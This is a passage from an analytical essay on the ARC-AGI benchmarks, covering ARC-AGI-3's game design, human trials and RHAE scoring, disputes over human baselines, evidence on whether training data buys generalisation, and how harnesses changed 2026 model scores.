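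The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player knows which of these actions are available but not what they do, and isn't told the rules or the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player must complete each game's levels in order. The first is an easy introduction, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

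ARC Prize's guide to writing games includes a very simple example. Coloured shapes appear on the grid, a click removes a shape, and the level ends when none are left. A new player might click on an empty cell and see nothing happen, then click on a shape, see it disappear, and guess that the goal is to clear the grid. The real games are harder because each has to contain several mechanics, and a bigger or faster version of one mechanic doesn't count as another.

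There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 private ones. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so the games could leak. ARC Prize keeps the private set for its competition. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, with few mechanics in common.

The designers did this because they think the public and private puzzles in the earlier tests were too similar. A developer could generate millions of puzzles like the public ones and train a model on them, which left little in the private set that was really new. The drawback of the new arrangement is that outside academics mostly have to work with the public games, which the designers say are not a valid measure of progress. *Schema* (2026), for example, tests an agent that models each game as a program,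 and it uses only the 25 public games because ARC Prize does not release the others for general academic use.

### Checks on novelty and luck

The designers use their program-length check to catch games that are too similar. It flags two games if one program could solve both in no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. This catches near-duplicates, but two games can pass and still have most of their ideas in common. Suppose each game takes 100 lines to solve and the solutions share 80 of them. A joint program needs those 80 lines once, plus 20 for each game, which makes 120. That is only 40% shorter than the 200 lines of the separate solutions, so the games pass. The check would be even more lenient if the separate solutions were the shortest possible. A program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either.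 It could be half the combined length only if both games needed solutions of equal length and one program of that length solved both.

The designers have a program play at random to check whether levels can be solved by luck. Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. To estimate the odds, they build a map of the game in which each point is a state and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. The program merges routes that reach the same state, which keeps the map small enough to search. The designers also run random players for up to a million steps, and these players must not solve any level after the introduction.

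Introductory levels can be easier to win by luck. Random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries. At the limit of one in 10,000 per level, the chance of winning four later levels in a row by luck would be one in ten thousand trillion. But a program can explore systematically without understanding anything, by keeping a record of where it has been and choosing actions it hasn't tried. The top two entries in a 2025 preview contest worked roughly like this. The designers rely on the scoring to deal with such programs, because each action lowers the score.

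### The human trials

Members of the public tested the games as the studio produced them, three days a week at a test centre in San Francisco. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The designers planned for ten people to try each game, and they kept a game only if at least two finished every level. Otherwise they sent it back to its developer, who could watch recordings to see where people got stuck.

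Each person could play a game only once. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that the aim is to measure how efficiently someone learns, and a second run would partly measure memory of the first. Players had about 20 minutes for each game, with a firm limit of 30, and a typical attempt lasted seven or eight minutes. The pay was much the same as for ARC-AGI-2, with $5 for each game a person finished.

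### The RHAE score

ARC-AGI-3 uses a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, which compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. For each level that the agent completes,

Level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h / a)²

where h is the baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. An agent that matches the baseline scores 1, and one that takes twice as many actions scores 0.25. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because later levels demand more understanding. The final result is the average over all games.

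Suppose a game has five levels, with baselines of 10, 12, 20, 30 and 40 actions. An agent completes the first four levels and fails the last.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.25 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 6.25 / 15, or 41.7%. The designers' example also has five levels, although their rules require at least six and the public games have six to ten.

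A separate cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10 / 15, or 66.7%. Without this cap, an agent that earned 1.15 on each of the first four levels would score 76.7%.

*ARC-AGI-3* prints the level formula differently, as min(1.15, h / a)², which also squares the cap and would allow a score of about 1.32. But its text gives the maximum as 115%, as does ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, where an AI that beats the baseline "can receive at most 1.15" on a level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also reports levels that earned this maximum. An agent reaches the cap when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. With a baseline of 20, for example, an agent that takes 18 actions would get (20 / 18)², or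 1.23, which the cap reduces to 1.15.

The baseline and the cap changed soon after the launch. Under the original rules, as described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and no level could score above 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline became the median player on 14 April and the cap rose to 115%. To find the median, the designers rank everyone who completed a level by number of actions and take the middle person or, if there are two, the one who took more actions.

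ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the scoring changed. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution however well someone played afterwards, so a baseline set by a very fast player partly measured luck. Under the old cap, a player who did very well on most levels also could not make up for one slow level. In the example, a player who earns the maximum on levels 1 to 4 and takes 48 actions on level 5, where the baseline is 40, scores 89.8% under the old cap and 99.8% under the new one. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

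### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, though not necessarily the same two each time. A game can meet this standard even if most people would fail it, so the claim doesn't show that a typical person can finish them all. If one person in five can finish a game, there is about a 62% chance that at least two of ten players will.

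In the published results for the public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another, called bp35, and only two of 12 finished a third. The hidden games are harder, so their completion rates are probably lower.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to produce a striking result. From the paper's graphs, momom2 estimates that an average person would score somewhere between 40% and 80%. The estimate is rough, but it is compatible with a completion rate of 42%, since people who don't finish still get credit for the levels they complete. In bp35, which has nine levels, a player who fails only the last can score up to 80%.

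ARC-AGI-2 has drawn the same criticism. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 98% for ARC-AGI-1 on ARC Prize's leaderboard was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles, while the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 pools the successes of many people. It argues that a comparable figure for ARC-AGI-2 would be about 53%. Chollet and colleagues themselves report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% if the attempts are averaged puzzle by puzzle.

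The critics are right that 100% is a poor comparison for a single AI system's score. The equivalent figure for AI would count a game as solved if any two of ten systems finished it. The two-person rule does serve the designers' purpose, which is to show that someone with no special training can finish each game. The pay may also have made people look worse than they are. According to the same post, players earned $5 per solution in a fixed amount of time, so the best way to make money was to abandon hard puzzles quickly. The ARC-AGI-3 testers saw some players do this and excluded their sessions.

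The small number of finishers also affects the RHAE baseline. If only two people complete a level, the baseline is the slower person's result. On the published counts, that would apply to the last level of bp35, so a fifth of that game's score would depend on how one person played. People who reach the last level are also likely to be better players than those who don't, so an unusually good group sets the baseline for later levels.

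### Whether the score should square efficiency

The designers square the efficiency ratio because they think the simple ratio is too generous to inefficient agents. Without squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%. The designers want a clear difference between the scores of agents that play almost as efficiently as a person and those that win by trying everything. Squaring lowers the score of an agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person from 10% to 1%.

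An agent that explores slowly and then understands the game perfectly loses most of its points, because RHAE counts exploratory actions like any others. RHAE can rank two agents differently than a simple ratio would. Suppose one agent finishes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, while another matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. A simple ratio gives the first agent 50% and the second 40%, whereas RHAE gives the first 25% and the second 40%.

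Chollet's own formula divides by priors plus experience, without squaring, so doubling a system's experience reduces its score by at most half. RHAE's squaring makes it stricter than the theory behind it, and has to be justified on practical grounds.

Squaring has mattered less for the strongest models than the designers expected. They thought AI systems would still need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that leading models instead tend either to fail or, once they understand a game, to play about as efficiently as people. Squaring makes little difference to the score in either case. It matters most for weaker agents that finish games by long searches, which it was meant to penalise.

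The cap has become a limitation when comparing strong agents. In one run, the agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reached the maximum score on 62% of the public levels it completed. An agent that needed half as many actions would have received the same RHAE score on those levels. momom2 had raised this problem earlier, objecting that the score would hide performance better than a person's.

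### The dispute over Core Knowledge

The designers have changed their list of priors since 2019. For ARC-AGI-3, they added simple physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing, and dropped counting. ARC Prize also defines Core Knowledge more loosely than the theory's name suggests, as abilities present at birth or acquired very early with little teaching. The changes may be sensible, but they show that the designers did not simply take an agreed list from psychology.

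Whether a piece of knowledge is innate matters little for a fair comparison, provided that all the people and systems taking the test have it. It is harder to be sure that the games require only this shared knowledge. The designers exclude letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Yet the player in ls20 has three lives, an idea that is puzzling to anyone who hasn't played video games. The first four keys also correspond to up, down, left and right, as in many other games. The people in the trials were adults with years of experience of screens, and AI models have been trained on a great deal of text about games.

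The designers can choose games for which other knowledge is of little use, but they can't remove that knowledge from a person or a model. They also don't measure how much of it a model has, which Chollet's formula would require. Researchers could test whether such knowledge helps people by comparing players who have spent years on video games with players who have hardly played any. If the experienced players needed far fewer actions, the human baseline would partly reflect what they had learned from other games.

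## Evidence on whether training data buys scores or generalisation

Chollet predicted in 2019 that extra training data would make a deep learning system better at tasks like those in the data without widening the range of tasks it could handle. If he was right, scores should fall when testers replace familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones, and more data of the same kind should not prevent the fall. Researchers who scale up models often expect instead that a model trained on enough different tasks will find methods the tasks share and be able to use them on new kinds of task.

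Both sides could be partly right, because a model might handle any new task that combines familiar parts but fail when the parts are new. Neither prediction accounts for what a system does during the test, which has mattered a great deal on ARC-AGI.

### ARC-AGI-1, from program search to o3

The 2020 contest drew 913 teams. The winning program scored about 20% by brute-force search over combinations of grid operations its author had written, such as cropping, rotating or recolouring a shape. With 100 operations, there are a million possible chains of three and 100 million of four. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this kind of search as the dominant approach for the next three years. Such a program gets nearly all its knowledge from its author, so its score shows little about the effect of training data.

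Language models gave a better test of that effect, because their developers increased training data enormously between 2020 and 2024. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, both answering directly. Base models still did poorly in March 2026. Over the same years these models improved greatly on most other benchmarks, so this is some of the best evidence for Chollet's prediction. However, the model received each grid as rows of numbers and had to write out the answer cell by cell without working, which many people would also find hard.

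In 2024 the best competitors used test-time training, the extra training on each puzzle that Jack Cole had used. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the top score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. The rules required teams to publish their methods. The team that scored 55.5% did not, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Their language model wrote grids as text. For each puzzle, they trained the model further on the examples, searched its possible outputs for likely answers, and kept the answers to which it still assigned a high probability when they rotated or reflected the puzzle.

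Three examples are very little to train on, so programs of this kind make altered copies of each puzzle. Rotating every grid in a puzzle by 90 degrees, or swapping red and blue throughout, gives a new puzzle with an equivalent rule. This relies on built-in knowledge about ARC, but the model still has to learn each rule during the test.

In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles at about $20 each, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize did not test the same model without that training and could not say how much it had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. It was a different model and used less computing power, so its lower score doesn't show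 how much the training helped either.

ARC Prize ran a later model, Qwen3.8-27B, on ARC-AGI-2 at several reasoning settings, which allows a cleaner comparison. This open reasoning model with 27 billion weights scored 1.5% with its reasoning switched off, 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at very high effort (cited in Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*). The training data were the same each time, so reasoning during the test must account for the difference. Training data still contributed, because the model learned to reason at length in training.

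Nguyen and Trinh also trained this model to answer without any reasoning, using 37,201 examples, most of them computer-generated puzzles. It scored 2.1%. This may be because the training didn't work, rather than because data alone isn't enough. Even after further training on real puzzles, the model solved none of the nine test grids they tried from puzzles in its own training set.

### What happened when the puzzles changed

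ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but used new puzzles, and scores fell sharply. The released version of o3 dropped from 53% to about 3%. The new puzzles were also harder, with people taking an average of about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1, so the drop doesn't prove that o3 had relied on familiarity with the older puzzles.

Small models that start with random weights help to separate these explanations, because they have not been trained on web data. The smallest, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights. It trains on a single puzzle, produces an answer and starts again with random weights for the next. During training it searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. *ARC Prize 2025* also describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million weights and revises a draft answer up to 16 times.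 Mithil Vakde's model, described in his post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trains for an hour and a half on the public training puzzles and on the examples from the puzzles it has to solve.

Other systems have a large language model propose solutions, test them on the examples and revise the best ones over many rounds. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives results for two such systems, by Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang.

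| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, as released | 53% | about 3% |
| Berman, using Grok 4 | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Pang | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| TRM | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's model | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences between systems mean little. Comparing each system's two scores, across a row, is more useful. CompressARC was not trained on any puzzles beforehand, so those in ARC-AGI-1 were no more familiar to it than the newer ones, yet its score fell by four-fifths. Greater difficulty alone can therefore cause a very large fall, so the drop between the two tests is poor evidence that the other systems had memorised ARC-AGI-1.

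These models also show that a system can reach a moderate score with very little data. That counts in their favour under Chollet's definition, though their designers built in some of the knowledge needed to solve the puzzles. For instance, CompressARC's network treats rotated and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, which would count as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula. All three models also solve only grid puzzles.

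The phrase "trained from scratch" can mislead, because it means only that a model did not start as a language model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a 76-million-weight model of this kind scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. It scored higher than the previous year's contest winner and had about a fiftieth as many weights. Its data efficiency depends on how many puzzles it trained on.

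### Synthetic puzzles

The previous year's winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, had relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, which a language model wrote along with the code to produce them. NVARC then trained a model with 4 billion weights on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. During the test, the system trained again on 128 altered copies of each puzzle's examples. It solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about 20 cents each.

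Much of the score depended on adaptation during the test. Nguyen and Trinh ran the model that NVARC later released and got an average of 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles. They got 10.42% when they left out the retraining and the search and had another model choose between the answers.

They then measured the effect of more training data. They wrote a generator that combines basic operations into rules, such as picking out the tallest object, outlining it and drawing the result. It kept a rule only if it behaved differently from every rule already kept on a fixed set of test grids, and a puzzle only if its examples ruled out a list of similar rules. This produced 12,000 rules and 95,993 puzzles.

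| Extra training for NVARC's model | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 4 |
| Real ARC puzzles | 31.72% | 22 |
| Real puzzles and 95,993 synthetic ones | 28.61% | 1 |
| Real puzzles and 5,580 synthetic ones | 28.06% | 1 |

The real set held only 1,147 different puzzles, some in two versions, but it gave the only gain. Scores for identical systems typically varied by about two points from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence. Still, none of the six models trained partly on synthetic puzzles and run alone beat the average score from training on real puzzles.

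Another of their experiments fits Chollet's prediction even better. They trained the model on about 1,000 real puzzles and 36,000 from a simpler generator that used just 72 rules. Its accuracy on new puzzles from the same rules rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but on a sample of 47 real ARC puzzles, which people had designed, it went from 9 correct answers to 8.

The results show that adding puzzles, even ones that are very varied by computational measures, is not enough when they vary in the wrong ways. They don't show that synthetic data can never help. The generated puzzles differed from real ones in obvious ways. In the larger collection, no answer was larger than its starting grid, and only 10% had the same dimensions as the starting grid, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. Nobody had checked that people could solve the generated puzzles. NVARC's own synthetic puzzles may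 have been better chosen.

### How a 2026 system solves the puzzles

ARC Prize announced the results of the next contest on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's system, Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from hidden puzzles. The systems ran offline, so they could not query a commercial model.

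*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Despite its name, that leaderboard uses semi-private puzzles. Several copies of a language model work on each puzzle separately. Each copy writes a program meant to turn the example inputs into their outputs, runs it and corrects it. A refiner stage then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers.

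For the puzzle about the most common shape, one copy might write a program that returns the largest shape. If this works on the first example but fails on the second, the copy can use the error to revise the program so that it counts shapes instead. A program that reproduces every example can still be wrong on the test grid. For instance, "copy the L-shape" would fit all the examples if the L-shape happened to be the most common in each, but it would fail on a test grid where another shape was more common. Comparing solutions from separate copies gives the refiner another chance to catch such a mistake.

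Frieder's system had twelve hours on four graphics processors to attempt 240 hidden puzzles, or about three minutes each, which is less than the average person takes. Much of the work therefore went into making a large model fit on the hardware and run quickly. Frieder also trained the model on records of its own attempts, and credits the result to many such choices rather than to any single component.

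Nguyen and Trinh's best score was 56.67%, using the same open model (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next), time limit and hardware. Both teams began with the same pretraining, so the 30-point difference must come from the software around the model and the further training. In the 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet recommended combining neural networks with a search through programs. Frieder's method is quite close to that, with the language model proposing the programs.

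The 2026 results therefore show little about what pretraining alone can do, but they are strong evidence against any broader claim that systems built on deep learning could not solve unseen puzzles of this difficulty.

### Whether developers partly bought the scores

ARC Prize thinks familiarity with this type of puzzle explains part of the progress. Its direct evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code unprompted. In that code, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. In the standard code for computer terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan, so the model almost certainly learned ARC's code from ARC material.

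Gemini 3's association of 3 with green shows exposure to ARC and little more. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so a developer that collected text from the web would have picked up many discussions of them without trying. The colour code does not reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle, but exposure to ARC does mean that the hidden puzzles were known unknowns for Gemini 3, new cases of a kind already in its training data.

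ARC Prize also describes how a developer could generate millions of training puzzles by repeating a cycle. In each round, a model writes new puzzles in ARC's style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The puzzles might cover the likely rules so densely that a model would hardly need to adapt during the test, much as a lookup table with enough stored cases can play a simple game.

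The foundation believes this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. But it has no training records to prove it, and *ARC Prize 2025* accepts that nobody outside the companies can say how many points such training added. The argument shows that a high score could have come from dense practice, not that any particular score did, so a score alone can't show how far a model generalises.

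Nguyen and Trinh tried part of this procedure on a small scale. They trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own correct solutions to real puzzles and improved how it used its time. Its score within the twelve-hour limit rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the gain came from the better use of time, as the original model had already scored 42.4% without a time limit. A large laboratory could train on thousands of times as many solutions, so this result is weak evidence of what it could gain.

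Their results also allow a rough check for memorised answers. ARC Prize chose the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-2 so that people found them equally hard. The untrained version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 49.9% on the public set in Nguyen and Trinh's tests and 42.4% on the semi-private set in ARC Prize's. With 120 puzzles in each set and different software in the two tests, that gap could easily arise without memorisation. A model that had memorised most of the public answers would have shown a much larger gap. The check can't detect familiarity with the style of the puzzles, because both sets have the same style.

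A more direct experiment would be to scramble the colour numbers in hidden puzzles before giving them to a model. The rules would stay the same, so any fall in the score would show how much the model had relied on ARC's usual colour numbering.

### Fresh versions of old tasks, and new tasks

A test with new items can measure different kinds of generalisation, depending on what it keeps from the old test. The 2019 rebuild of ImageNet's test set used new photographs of the old categories, so it tested only local generalisation. A stronger design compares performance on new cases of old tasks with performance on entirely new tasks.

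*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave a model a series of 200 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles based on 25 rules, with each rule recurring on new grids. The model could ask for an example or submit an answer. The penalty was one point for each example or wrong answer and 16 points for failing a puzzle. The model then attempted new grids for the 25 old rules, as well as 100 puzzles with rules that had not appeared in the series. The researchers measured how much its experience reduced the penalty, compared with the same model starting fresh each time.

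| What the system kept | Saving on old rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3%, within chance |
| Its own notes | None | None |
| Changed weights, after training on 25 rules | 57% | 29% |
| Changed weights, after training on 50 rules | Not compared here | 40% |
| Changed weights, after training on 100 rules | Not compared here | 39% |

These figures are for Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model. The stored programs are a clear case of skill without wider generalisation. They worked well when a puzzle reused an old rule, even with new grids, but were almost useless when the rule was new. Anyone who tested the system only on new versions of familiar puzzles would have greatly overestimated what it had learned.

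Lenton and colleagues got a different result when they trained the small model's weights to imitate a stronger model. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles, up from between 13 and 26. Some of the gain came from learning to use the software, which had confused the untrained model. But written advice on how to play raised the untrained model's score only to between 22 and 33, so the training had also taught the model something about solving such puzzles.

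This is real evidence against the view that training data add only narrow skill. However, the new puzzles were still ARC puzzles and probably combined many of the same basic operations. They were also public, so the small model or its teacher might have seen them in pretraining. Starting each comparison from the same model removes some of that advantage, but not whatever the teacher passed on. The saving also stopped growing after 50 rules, which would be unexpected if more variety kept widening the model's abilities.

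### What varied training does in controlled experiments

Researchers can avoid most doubts about whether a model has already seen the test material by building simple tasks and training small models only on those tasks. Many of these experiments study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used tasks in which the output is a weighted sum of ten input numbers. The ten weights define the task and can be pictured as a direction in ten-dimensional space. The model saw up to 50 examples and had to predict an output. The researchers trained it only on tasks within a certain angle of one fixed direction, then tested it on tasks from every direction.

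In *When can in-context learning generalize*, models trained on a narrow range of tasks did well inside that range and badly outside it. Once the range reached about 120 degrees, they did almost equally well on all tasks, including those in the opposite direction from the centre of their training. This is the sudden widening of generalisation that advocates of varied training predict.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions the directions within 120 degrees of a fixed one make up about 94% of all directions. When the researchers added random noise to the examples, the range had to reach 135 degrees, which covers more than 99%. The models had therefore been trained on most of the possible tasks before they mastered the rest. But they already showed some ability to generalise beyond a range of 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of all directions. They did better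 on distant tasks than a method that always chose the nearest task in that range.

Goddard and colleagues also found that, with only a few examples to learn from, a narrowly trained model beat a standard general method on tasks within its range, because its assumptions ruled out most answers in advance. The same assumptions made it worse on other tasks. The No Free Lunch theorems describe this trade-off, which explains why a model's fast learning on familiar kinds of task does not predict how quickly it will learn others.

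*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in several settings, including drawing balls from urns. Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, finds a limit on this generalisation in a simplified type of model. If the training tasks point east and north, the trained model can also handle a task that points north-east, because that direction is a combination of the two. It can't handle a task that points upwards. Goddard and colleagues didn't test this harder case, because every training range in their experiment contained enough directions to make up all the others.

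When tasks are less tidy, which ones a network trains on can matter more than how many. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks with whole numbers, such as adding or reversing digits. They then gave each network 20 examples of a new task, subtracting one from a given number. A network trained on four tasks got 0.3% right, while one trained on eight got 72%.

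The jump may not show the benefit of variety, because one of the four added tasks was finding the number one above a given number. When the researchers removed that task, accuracy fell to 17%. Networks trained on all 16 tasks reached only 21%, partly because they had less practice at each, and doubling the training raised this to 36%. The eight-task networks also did poorly on other new tasks, scoring 8% on a form of addition and 0% on sorting.

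A large language model may find connections between tasks that these tiny models miss. Still, the experiments all show that varied training can produce ability at tasks missing from the data, contrary to the strictest reading of Chollet's prediction. They also show that this ability depends on what the new task has in common with the old ones. Researchers who report success on a new task should therefore say how many training tasks there were and how close the nearest one was to the new task.

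### Chollet's later view

Chollet has changed his assessment of AI systems as the systems have changed. In 2017 and 2019 he said deep learning was capable of only local generalisation, and in June 2024 he still held that a language model with fixed weights did not learn during use. After the o3 result in December 2024, he called that model a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. *ARC Prize 2025*, which he wrote with three colleagues, says that reasoning systems have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence". ARC Prize (2025) put the invention of these systems on a par with that of language models.

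Chollet's acceptance of o3's result is less of a reversal than it may seem, because he has kept his view of base models. His 2019 paper allowed for better methods, provided that researchers measured the knowledge and data those methods needed. Nobody had those measurements for o3, so his own standard did not require him to accept its result.

More recently, Chollet has claimed that reasoning models work reliably where the underlying model has enough knowledge of the field and the task gives an exact signal of whether an answer is right. He and his colleagues say human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in the same way.

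People, like machines, reason better about familiar things, so the difference between them is one of degree. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people must choose which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, and most get it wrong. When other researchers changed the rule to one about drinking age, most people got it right, although the logic was the same.

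The condition about knowledge is hard to test because its authors don't say how much knowledge is enough. If a model succeeds in some field, one can always say that its training must have covered the field, and if it fails, that the training had a gap. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure the coverage first and then predict the result, as the experiments with small artificial tasks do. The ARC-AGI-3 games are some evidence against it, since they exclude outside knowledge as far as possible and models' scores on them still rose from below 1% to over 80% within nine months of the launch, though developers may have trained their models on similar games in that time.

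Results in mathematics fit the claim better. Mathematics meets both conditions, since mathematicians have written an enormous amount and a computer can check a formal proof. AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize's 2026 announcement pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. But in January 2026 Chollet and his colleagues had also said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained science fiction. A proof of such a famous conjecture within the year makes that remark look too confident, even if the proof took far more computation than they would call efficient.

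They also expected that closing the remaining gap in ARC-AGI-2 scores would mainly take engineering, while closing the gap in efficiency would take new scientific ideas. They were right about the scores. The gap in computing efficiency closed faster than they suggested, since the best contest entry rose from 24% to 91.25% in one year while competitors still had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. These results don't show the same progress in using training data efficiently, because the leading entries started from language models with vast amounts of pretraining.

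There is good evidence that checking answers helps. The company Poetiq wrote software that had Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, check them and improve them. This raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. It is much harder to find out whether reasoning models fail on tasks where answers can't be checked exactly. Researchers need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones to count successes, so most of the evidence comes from fields that have one. A model could be improving just as quickly at giving advice or choosing a research question, and the usual benchmarks would be slow to show it.

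## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over what counts as the system

Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 by 23 points without changing the model. The credit could go to the model, to the model and the software as a single system, or to the people who wrote the software. This question is hard to avoid with ARC-AGI-3, because a language model can't play its games without a harness, the software that sends the model each grid, passes its moves to the game and controls how much of the game's history the model can see. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

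### The scores during 2026

Leading models could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, with 0.50%, and *ARC-AGI-3* lists the models from Google, OpenAI and xAI at between 0.1% and 0.4%. The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at less than its maximum reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

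| Month | Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | Standard, launch version | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |
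| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Probably provider adapter | 97.7% |

The November figures for the standard harness come from Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. The other November figures come from ARC Prize's own results table, which also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%. ARC Prize does not label the harness there, but the provider adapter almost certainly produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%, because that is far above the model's score on the standard harness and the table's figure for GPT-6 matches the one from the adapter.

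The harness even affects which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by about two points with the adapter. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so a two-point gap near the top of the scale may be due to chance.

Many other models scored low on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, although it had solved 78.1% of the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Claude Haiku 5.5 had solved 61.3% of those puzzles but scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

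### What the two harnesses keep between moves

A model's weights do not change while it plays, so at each move it has only its training and whatever the harness sends it. The standard harness sends a record of recent moves and any notes the model wrote in its replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see no more than about 42 grids at a time.

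Suppose a model presses a key, sees a red block stop at a grey cell, and works out in its private reasoning that grey cells are solid and that it should look for a gap. If its reply contains only the next move, it will have to work this out again on the following move. If the reply also says "grey is solid, look for a gap", the model will see that note on later moves, until the harness drops it because of its age.

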